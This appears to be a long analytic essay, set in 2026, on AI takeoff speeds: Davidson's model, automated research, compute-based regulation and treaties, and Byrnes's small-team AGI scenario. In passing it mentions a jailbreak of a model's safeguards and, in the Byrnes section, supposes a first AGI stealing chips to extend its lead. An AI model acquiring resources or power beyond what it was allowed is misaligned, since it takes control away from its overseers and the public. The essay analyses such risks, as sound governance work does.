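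Tests of ordinary work support the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures from inside AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He found the gap was growing.

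Some of that gap may arise because researchers give vaguer and harder work to agents they trust more, which holds down the agents' success rate. But this seems unlikely to explain a full factor of 33, and Hong's results suggest that the tests overstate what the models can do.

Developers have improved models generation by generation, and the models now do some things better than nearly any person without setting off an intelligence explosion. In the first two items on his list, Yudkowsky said that something like this should not happen. His defence would be that the models still lack the ability he cared about most. He expected foom when an AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite the standard textbook, and an AI that can't design a useful evaluation probably can't do that yet.

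### Mathematics and hacking in 2026

Some results from 2026 look like jumps. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong user djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months. That is more than in 1992 to 2025 combined, when no year had more than four. AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

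Cyberattacks are a similar case. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) tested whether models could break into a simulated company network without help. Both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for the newer one. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. As recently as April, no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network. It helped that the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

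A smooth improvement can produce this sort of result when a task has many steps and one failure ruins it. Imagine an attack with 50 steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack in about one run in 200. At 99% it succeeds 61% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 95% of the time. Its error rate per step has fallen tenfold each time, but anyone who only sees whether the attack worked will think the model went from hopeless to reliable almost at once. Real attackers can retry a failed step, which weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

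Open problems in mathematics bunch together in difficulty for another reason. Many good mathematicians have tried and failed to solve them, so a lot of them lie just beyond human ability. A model that gradually passes that level will suddenly be able to solve many of them. AI companies are also using a great deal of computation on famous problems, which they weren't doing five years ago.

This partly supports both men. Christiano can point to the steady curve underneath, but Yudkowsky had said that such a curve would be little comfort if nobody knew in advance which point on it mattered. For example, if a model can break into a bank's network this month but couldn't last month, the bank has experienced a jump even though the curve is steady.

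### Davidson's takeoff model

In a 2023 report, Tom Davidson tried to quantify the gradualist view. His central quantity is effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computation.

1. Developers train AI with a certain amount of effective compute, which determines the share of human jobs it can do, weighted by their economic value.
2. Going from 20% of jobs to 100% takes much more effective compute. Davidson's central guess was about 10,000 times as much.
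3. Effective compute grows each year as companies spend more, chips get cheaper and algorithms improve.
4. AI takes over some of the work of improving chips and algorithms, so research gets more labour and both improve faster.
5. The next year's training runs use more effective compute, AI can do more jobs, and the cycle repeats until it can do all of them.

The main result in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* is that AI would take about three years to go from 20% of jobs to 100%, and would become significantly superhuman within another year. It compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but still dangerous.

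A rough calculation shows how much the feedback matters. If effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, as Davidson and Cotra expected in normal times, it would take 7.2 years to grow by a factor of 10,000. Doing so in three years would require 22-fold growth a year, and the extra growth would have to come from AI's help with research and from heavier spending. Crox estimates that effective compute has actually grown 10.7-fold a year, a rate that would cover the gap in 3.9 years without further acceleration. These times depend just as much on the factor of 10,000, which is a guess without much evidence behind it. If the true factor is a million, each of them is 50% longer.

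The result is closer to Yudkowsky's view than the word "gradual" suggests, because he could accept a foom of two years and Davidson's takeoff lasts about four. They disagree more about whether takeoff would happen inside one project and whether anyone would anticipate it.

### Can automated research speed up on fixed hardware?

Chip factories take years to build, so the fastest versions of takeoff depend on AI researchers improving software with the chips they already have. They would need to run experiments on those chips. Yudkowsky often imagined minds that run a million times as fast as ours and do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. To such a mind, a week-long training experiment would seem to last 19,000 years.

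Economists describe this kind of problem with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Y is research output, K is computation for experiments and L is research labour, all set to 1 at the start. The weights are equal for simplicity. The elasticity σ measures how easily labour can replace computation. When σ is near zero, each researcher needs a fixed amount of computation, so adding researchers without adding computation doesn't increase output. When σ is high, researchers can largely make up for missing experiments.

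Suppose automation multiplies research labour by 100 and the chips stay the same. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and output rises from 1 to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/100), or 1.98. Even with infinite labour, output could only reach 2. If σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, and output rises tenfold.

The AI researchers also have to run on something. If they take half the chips away from experiments, K falls to 0.5.

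| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 100 times the labour | Output if AI researchers also take half the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 7.1 |
| 2.58 | 35 | 34 |

At σ = 0.5, a company that gave half its cluster to a hundredfold larger research staff would gain nothing.

The last row uses a real estimate. In 2025, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu fitted functions of this kind to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their basic version gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would allow automated research to advance very quickly. They then assumed that progress depends on the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. On that assumption, a growing stock of chips allows few extra experiments, because the experiments grow too, and the estimate fell to about zero. The same data therefore support a huge acceleration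 or none, depending on whether small experiments are good enough. Josephson and Davidson disagreed about this when they argued over how people find better algorithms.

The formula may not hold at such extremes. Nobody has observed a company with a hundred times the researchers and the same chips, so every estimate comes from much smaller changes. A very able researcher might also choose better experiments or stop failed ones early, which would help in somewhat the same way as more computation. Davidson and a co-author at Forethought were optimistic in 2025, giving about a 60% chance that fully automated AI research would fit more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

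Some direct evidence of how much AI helps with AI research was available by late 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents complete research tasks from its staff unaided. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

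If research consisted entirely of two-to-four-hour tasks and checking the agents' work took no time, people would still have to do 54% of the research and would finish 1.85 times as fast. The real gain must be smaller, because checking takes time and some research tasks are much longer.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured the help more directly, by randomly giving participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and asking them to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a small pilot on one well-defined task. No one worked without AI, and the gain over doing so could be larger.

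METR also studied Anthropic's overall progress. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that the company's scores on its own index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence.

In the CES function with equal weights and a fixed number of chips, a 1.9-fold rise in output takes 3.6 times the research labour if σ is 1, and 19 times if σ is 0.5. Neither OpenAI's success rates nor METR's pilot suggests that AI yet adds as much as a 19-fold increase in staff would. Either computation is less of a bottleneck than the lower elasticity implies, or a good part of the acceleration came from something other than AI's contribution to research. Anthropic was also buying chips very quickly, and its scores may have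 risen faster than its models' general usefulness.

Smooth growth so far does not rule out a later acceleration, because most of the speedup from automating research comes when the last tasks are automated. If AI does half the work and people do the rest, research goes at most twice as fast. At 90% the limit is ten times as fast, and at 99% it is a hundred. Even if AI's share of the work rose at a steady rate, a company could therefore see modest gains for years and then very large ones, unless a shortage of chips limited the speedup.

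OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, the most useful measure will be how fast its models improve relative to its supply of chips. A large speed-up with little extra hardware would be the best evidence yet for Yudkowsky's side, even if it took two years and everyone could see it happening.

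## How did compute become something governments can regulate?

If AI research does speed up sharply, a government may want to slow it down, and it will need something to regulate. Early writers on AI risk expected a race for insights, which would have left governments very little to regulate. An inspector can't count insights, and if a few ordinary computers were enough to use them, an AI project would have looked like any other small software company.

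Ideas are hard to control, even when a government knows about them, because anyone who has an algorithm can easily copy it for others. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of RSA, an encryption method that the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

Early writers therefore looked for plans that didn't depend on a regulator. In 2008 Yudkowsky compared strategies by how much cooperation they required. He argued that a worldwide ban on AI research would need nearly everyone to comply, but a single team with enough talent and money could build a safe AI first. This was why his institute did its research, and part of why it was secretive.

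The main alternative was to watch researchers, which Bostrom considered in *Superintelligence*. A person can do AI research with a personal computer, or even pen and paper. But most able researchers have published papers, taken degrees or posted on forums, and an intelligence agency could use these traces to work out who knows whom. Bostrom thought a project that was secret from the start would be harder to find, since it could pose as an ordinary software business. Watching researchers also means keeping files on people who have broken no law. Sastry and colleagues point out that privacy and freedom of thought rightly limit what governments can do to control talent.

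### What makes chips different

Scaling gave governments a physical object to regulate. Sastry and 18 co-authors, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, argued that compute has four properties that make it easier to govern than the other inputs to AI.

Large concentrations of compute are detectable. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in several of the laws below, would take about 25,000 H100s three months at half their peak speed. Those chips would draw about 32 megawatts, not counting cooling, based on the power rating that Sastry and colleagues give for Nvidia's servers. A site that size needs permits and a large grid connection, and satellites can photograph it. But a photograph doesn't show what the machines are doing, and most large data centres run ordinary software.

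Compute is also excludable, meaning whoever holds the chips can keep other people from using them, if necessary by unplugging the chips. Two users can't use the same computing power at once, though they can use the same algorithm.

Inspectors can measure compute by counting chips and looking up how fast each one runs, but nobody can measure a research team's talent that way.

Finally, a few companies dominate the supply chain, so a regulator has few firms to deal with. A buyer that loses access can't quickly find another source, because the lithography machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

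| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are the judgments of Sastry and colleagues, not measurements. The last column explains why they want governments to regulate development as well as use. Once a model exists, someone can run a copy on too few chips for an inspector to notice, and anyone who steals the weights won't obey deployment rules. A model could also do harm inside the company that built it, before its release.

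### Seeing, allocating and enforcing

Governments can use compute most simply to find out who is building which AI systems. Developers rent most of their chips, so a government can require cloud companies to identify their customers and report very large computing jobs. Sastry and colleagues also discuss an international register of AI chips, and ways to check what a data centre is running without exposing its customers' data.

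Governments can also influence who gets compute. They might subsidise chips for university researchers or for defensive uses such as finding software flaws, or pool their chips in a joint international project. Withholding chips from everyone would slow the whole field.

Enforcement is the most ambitious use. Manufacturers could limit the connections between chips so that nobody could link enough chips for a huge training run. A chip might also need remote permission to keep working, or a large run might need approval from several parties.

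The 19 authors disagreed about which of these ideas were desirable, and some of the technology still needed basic research. Anyone who could switch off other people's chips would have a lot of power, and a reporting system could leak commercial secrets. They recommended leaving small-scale computing alone and reviewing the controls regularly.

### Chips, then thresholds

The first major controls were motivated more by rivalry with China than by AI safety. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China. The rule set limits based on a chip's speed and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China a version of its chip with slower connections, and in October 2023 the department rewrote the rule to cover that version too.

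Later that month, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to notify the government before training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and to share the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. No publicly known model had reached the training threshold when Biden signed the order. The Trump administration rescinded the order in January 2025 (Hoover Institution, 2026).

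The European Union set its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ FLOP. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this poses "systemic risk", and gives the developer extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption.

California revived the American compute threshold in a law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Frontier developers must publish basic information about each model they release and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state a summary of any risk assessments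 for models they use internally.

New York and Illinois followed California. New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version replaced the cost test with California's revenue test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois used the same compute and revenue tests in SB 315, which became law on 6 July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that only the Illinois law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, and later ones up to $3 million.

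| Rule | In force | What brings a chip, model or company under it |
|---|---|---|
| US chip export controls | From October 2022 | Performance of the chip |
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 to January 2025 | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | From August 2025 | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| California SB 53 | From January 2026 | 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Same as California |
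| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027, audits from 2028 | Same as California |
| US pre-release access framework | Ordered June 2026 | Score on a classified test of cyber ability |
| Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | The two models by name |

The revenue test exempts small companies, and better algorithms don't make it obsolete. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) goes further and argues that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models.

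But a revenue threshold works poorly for companies that sell nothing, such as Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, which has raised a lot of money without offering a product. Under SB 53, a company like that would still have to report critical incidents once it passed 10²⁶ operations. It would not have to publish a safety plan or send the state assessments of its internal models, and it would not have to produce a model report until it released a model. The law is therefore weakest for the sort of project the early writers worried about most.

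### Washington turns to capability

In 2026 the federal government began singling out models by their capabilities. President Trump signed an order on 2 June, after Anthropic's Mythos had shown unusual skill at hacking. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency would use a classified test of cyber ability to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Their developers could then give the government up to 30 days' access before a wider release. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the order expressly rules out a mandatory licence. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the president couldn't lawfully have created one without a statute.

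Ten days later, Anthropic received a much more forceful instruction, an export control directive to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). To be sure of complying, the company shut off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

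Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. It replied that the technique had found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government lifted the restrictions at the end of June and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July.

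OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and received approval for a broad launch in July. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, argues that companies can hardly call the framework voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The think tank is a political opponent of the administration, but the sequence of events supports its description. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) adds that the government still hadn't published the framework in October, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

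The June directive took effect quickly because Anthropic could switch off the models itself, which it could not have done if their weights had been open. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that for open-weight models, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

Capability tests measure something closer to what governments care about, but they can't be run until there is a model to test. A developer can work out the compute for a training run before it starts. SB 53 directs the officials who review its definitions to prefer ones that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify, which favours compute.

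### How long does a threshold last?

A compute threshold is useful only as long as compute is a good guide to danger, and better algorithms weaken that connection. Suppose training becomes three times as efficient each year. After three years, a developer can match a 10²⁶ FLOP model with

10²⁶ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is below both the European and American thresholds. The table shows the same calculation for the lower and higher rates in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, and for Anson Ho's best guess.

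| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after three years | H100s for a three-month run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 25,000 |
| 2.1-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2,700 |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 930 |
| 10-fold | 10²³ | 25 |

The last row is probably too pessimistic for a regulator, since much of the measured progress helps large runs more than small ones. But even 930 chips would draw only about 1.2 megawatts, so a satellite would help much less in finding them.

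Meanwhile, growing budgets push more models over any fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10²⁶. A regulator who wants to cover only the frontier would need to keep raising the threshold. One who wants to cover every model above a certain level of ability would need to keep lowering it, because rising efficiency lets developers reach that level with less compute. If the largest runs grow fivefold and efficiency triples each year, two thresholds that start out equal will differ by a factor of more than 3,000 after three years. California's yearly review can recommend a change in either direction, but legislators would have to decide which purpose the law serves.

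Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is very uncertain and changes quickly, and called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites her when listing ways to get around thresholds. For example, a developer can use distillation, or fine-tune an existing model with typically less than 1% of the compute used to pretrain it.

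Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls thresholds simple but imprecise, and treats them as a way to select models for closer examination. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, regard capability tests as a supplement to thresholds and effective compute as a promising measure. Using compute as a first filter is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because an examination can clear them. It helps less with dangerous models below the threshold, which nobody has to examine.

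### Thinking time, scattered chips and smuggling

Inference offers another way around a threshold. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that someone could take a model below the threshold and spend enough on inference to match a model above it. A law could try to count inference too, but then the same model would be regulated for some uses and not for others.

This has limits, because older models stop benefiting from extra computation at inference. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* doubts that a GPT-4-level model could make good use of 100,000 times its usual computation without much more research. One fix it suggests is a lower threshold alongside the one at 10²⁶. Sastry and colleagues note that very large-scale inference also needs many chips, so a government can at least find out who has the capacity for it. That doesn't help with a single user who spends heavily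 on one dangerous problem.

Developers might also spread a training run over many sites. If they divided the 25,000 chips among 100 buildings, each building would hold 250 chips and draw about a third of a megawatt, which is normal for a commercial site. Sastry and colleagues accept that this could make large runs harder to detect. But the developer would still have to buy or rent 25,000 chips, so sales records and a chip register would remain useful even if satellite photographs did not. Training across distant sites is also less efficient.

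Smuggling makes those records less reliable. American investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of the company. The case shows that chips leave a trail of sales and customs documents, but investigators can take years to follow it.

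Chinese companies could also get around the controls legally by renting American chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against this. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia and certain other countries now have to identify their end users. It also adds licensing requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Some senators want the department to track the chips themselves, as Sastry and colleagues' register would.

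The chip controls have not given American companies a long lead in capability, at least on public tests, though the gap might have been even smaller without them. A country short of chips can stay close through copying and distillation, which makes controlling compute a much less reliable way to control capability.

### Capping compute by treaty

Some people want to use limits on compute to stop the most dangerous AI projects. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed that countries ban any AI system above an agreed amount of computation. Four MIRI researchers later published a more detailed plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under this plan, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and check compliance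 by tracking AI chips and verifying how their owners use them. People could keep using current, safe AI. The plan relies heavily on verification because it is meant for countries that don't trust each other. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

A cap has to be more accurate than a reporting threshold, because one dangerous model trained below the cap could defeat its purpose. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could lower the limit as algorithms improve. This would work for a while, but if algorithmic efficiency tripled every year for ten years, a cap that began at 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in about 39 days. The agency would then have to inspect individual chips.

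Progress would probably be slower than that under a treaty, and Scher and colleagues want to ensure this by banning research that leads towards superintelligence. The ban would again require governments to watch researchers as well as machines. Governments would have one advantage over the agencies Bostrom imagined, because the cap would slow any research that depends on large experiments.

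## Could a new paradigm bring back the small team?

A cap on computing would hardly slow research that needs only small experiments, and a minority of AI safety researchers expect AGI to come from such research. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety at the nonprofit Astera Institute, defends a modern version of Yudkowsky's "brain in a box in a basement" scenario in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He estimates that over 95% of people in his field think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. He thinks these models will never reach it, whatever developers add to them, and that somebody will find a different kind of algorithm, probably within 5 to 25 years.

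In the essay, Byrnes says he believes language models will fall short. He doesn't try to prove this, but works out what would follow from it.

### One design that can learn anything

Byrnes counts an AI as AGI only if it could come up with a business idea, found the company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. Language models can do parts of this, but people have to keep stepping in. Groups of people can do all of it without outside help, so some algorithm must be able to do it too.

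Byrnes thinks that algorithm is mostly in the cortex, the folded outer part of the brain. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He believes it runs much the same learning algorithm everywhere and starts out random. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of how it works, and nobody has turned one into a program with practical uses. Like Yudkowsky, he points to the small genome and the short time since humans and chimpanzees separated. Humans learned to farm, do science and build rockets with the same brain design.

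Byrnes thinks nobody will need to do research to fit an AGI to each new job. He expects it to learn by practising, as a person can get better at piloting an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in a few hours. Most people who expect AGI think this research will still be needed, but that AI will take it over.

He guesses that one gaming graphics chip would be enough to run such an AI at human speed, and even to train it from scratch. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the compute developers were using in 2022. OpenAI trained GPT-4 that year with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a thousandth would be about 2 × 10²² FLOP. In practice he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks. Ten H100s running at half their peak speed would take about 46 days, so his estimates are roughly consistent.

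He also expects that getting from a version that seems irrelevant to a superintelligent one will take very little work, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by Kokotajlo and others, puts millions of person-years of research between those points. Byrnes argues that language models get most of their ability by imitating human writing, which makes them useful early but poor at going beyond what people already know. An AI that learns as a brain does has to start from scratch, as AlphaZero did at Go. He therefore expects most of the work to come before it can do anything a language model can't, and few people to notice it until it is nearly finished. After that, its developers can add neurons, speed it up and run many copies.

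Byrnes thinks this last stretch would take two years at most and might happen within a single training run. It wouldn't require the AI to improve its own code, which is the main way his view differs from Yudkowsky's. Once the method was known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could use it, and a regulator would gain little from knowing where the giant data centres are. His scenario doesn't require a secret project either, because he expects progress toward AGI to come from researchers who experiment with toy models and publish the results.

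### How much a brain proves

The best evidence for Byrnes's view may be a comparison with GPT-3. A reader commenting on *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that a human lifetime takes roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about what OpenAI used to train GPT-3, yet the person ends up able to do far more. The reader estimates that this much computation cost about $200,000 in 2025 and expects the price to fall to $30,000 within five years.

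Estimates of the brain's speed vary widely, so the table applies that price to several of them.

| Basis for the estimate | FLOP | Time on ten H100s at half speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess for training an AGI | 2 × 10²² | 46 days | $13,000 |
| Moravec's 1998 figure for the brain, over 20 years | 6 × 10²² | 5 months | $40,000 |
| The reader's figure for a lifetime | 3 × 10²³ | 2 years | $200,000 |
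| Cotra's figure for the brain, over 20 years | 6 × 10²⁴ | 40 years | $4 million |

A small company could afford even the computation in the last row by renting a thousand chips for five months. If someone knew how to make a machine learn as efficiently as a brain, a small team could pay for the training.

The claim about a single gaming chip is harder to believe. A brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, and storing one byte for each would fill the memory of more than a thousand H100s. Byrnes has to assume that a good program could work with much less memory, which might be true, but the brain isn't evidence for it.

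Learning from little data also doesn't always mean learning with little computation. Suppose a person takes in a billion words while growing up, about a ten-thousandth of what a small modern language model is trained on. By the reader's estimate, the brain then performs 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per word. Training a language model with a trillion parameters takes 6 × 10¹² operations per token, a fiftieth as many. This comparison overstates how much computation the brain spends on each word, because the brain is also seeing and moving. Still, people may need less data partly because they do much more computation on each piece of it.

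None of this shows that anyone can find the algorithm. Evolution found it through an enormous search, which also produced the drives that make a child pay attention to faces and speech. Human engineers search more cleverly and have the finished brain to study. Byrnes thinks that once they understand the broad outline, they will quickly get the details from some 100,000 neuroscience papers. But researchers have had much of that literature for years, and by his own account they have spent decades and billions of dollars without success.

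Experience is another obstacle. To fit 20 years of it into two weeks, an AI would have to learn roughly 500 times as fast as a person. Many copies could read or practise in simulations at the same time and pool what they learned. Laboratory experiments and customers' decisions would be harder to speed up.

Some readers doubt that AI is missing any secret of the cortex. One quotes Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and AI, as saying that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Another, who has modelled the basal ganglia, a group of structures deeper in the brain, thinks the cortex does roughly what a transformer does and that language models lack something like those deeper structures. If so, AGI would probably be a language model with additions, and the companies that own the best language models would have a head start.

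### Half-built versions

Another reader argues that evolution keeps only changes that help immediately, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many steps that were each useful. Researchers who found some of those steps should then get a partly capable AI and might need years to find the rest. But people copying a finished machine don't have to follow the order in which it developed. Someone who rebuilds a steam engine piece by piece may get no motion until the last piece is in place.

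Byrnes replies that early versions may well work badly, but that they won't impress anyone until they can do something language models can't, and by then the work will be nearly finished. This becomes more plausible as language models improve, because they raise the standard a new approach has to beat.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, makes the most detailed objection. He expects the new method to work first in an inefficient form on a very large cluster. He thinks somebody with far more chips will have used the method to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. Developers could also combine the method with imitation of human text to get useful results sooner, which would make progress more gradual.

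Byrnes doubts that imitation would help. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means. A reflex to repeat Bob's words in similar situations would hinder her learning. Greenblatt answers that developers only have to find some use for human data, and that language models have shown how useful it can be. The history of game-playing programs supports him, since AlphaGo learned from human games before AlphaZero learned without them.

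The two also interpret AlphaZero's progress differently. Byrnes thinks it shows that a system that can reach human level will soon pass it. Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one took 30 to 300 times as much computation. At that ratio, a team with ten chips that reached the first level in a few weeks would need several years to reach the second, unless it found more chips.

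Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance to a strict version of the scenario, in which a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. Byrnes allows up to two years, so he could be mostly right even if this doesn't happen. Greenblatt considers sudden progress in general more likely, giving about a 10% chance to a jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress before AI can fully automate AI research.

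### Would the new method reward scale too?

Byrnes lists more neurons, higher speed and many cooperating copies among the ways to improve on the human brain. A developer can buy all of these with more chips. His new paradigm would therefore make it cheaper to enter the field, but larger developers would still have an advantage, as they did with the transformer, whose gains grew with the budget.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 1.74 million H100s. If ten H100s were enough to train one human-level AI, that capacity could train 174,000 at once, or perhaps one vastly larger AI. The small team would need to do something decisive before a company like OpenAI copied its method.

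Timing then matters more than the cost of training. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model in 130 days. Large companies would have plenty of time to adopt the idea and overtake its inventors if the new AI took two years to go from its first impressive result to superintelligence, but they might have none if it took two weeks. Byrnes thinks the first such AI could also extend its lead by stealing chips and using them to gain more. The small team's chances depend on the 0 to 30 person-years, the least certain number in his argument.

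### Who will find the idea?

An obvious objection to Byrnes is that if a much better algorithm existed, somebody would have found it by now. He replied that the Riemann hypothesis was still unsolved despite a $1 million prize. Even billions of dollars might not have been enough to solve it, he wrote, yet the proof could still turn out to be elegant, since many proofs look simple only in hindsight.

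On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with Claude. This supports Byrnes's reply in one respect, because mathematicians had missed a proof for 167 years, and a long failure to find something is only weak evidence that it isn't there.

But the way the proof came about fits poorly with another of his claims. *Foom & Doom 1* predicted that people would discover the new paradigm, and that language models would help only as search engines and programming libraries do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes a statement in which Alpöge describes a much larger role for Claude. Alpöge thought of combining two earlier ideas and steered the work to the right setting. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and made dozens of suggestions that left him in awe. His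 timeline starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends 41 days later. A week before the announcement, forecasters had expected a proof in about 2035.

AI had improved quickly at this kind of work. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a 2025 test of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known solution to 23 and matched it on 36. One of the mathematicians thought an expert could have found any of the results in a few months. In July 2026, Claude settled the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, although a mathematician told Fortune (2026) that he would still like "to be able to tell a story" about the answer. In August, James Maynard of Oxford told Scientific American that Claude's work on prime numbers seemed to supply the "new real idea" that the problem needed. The same article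 said that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier.

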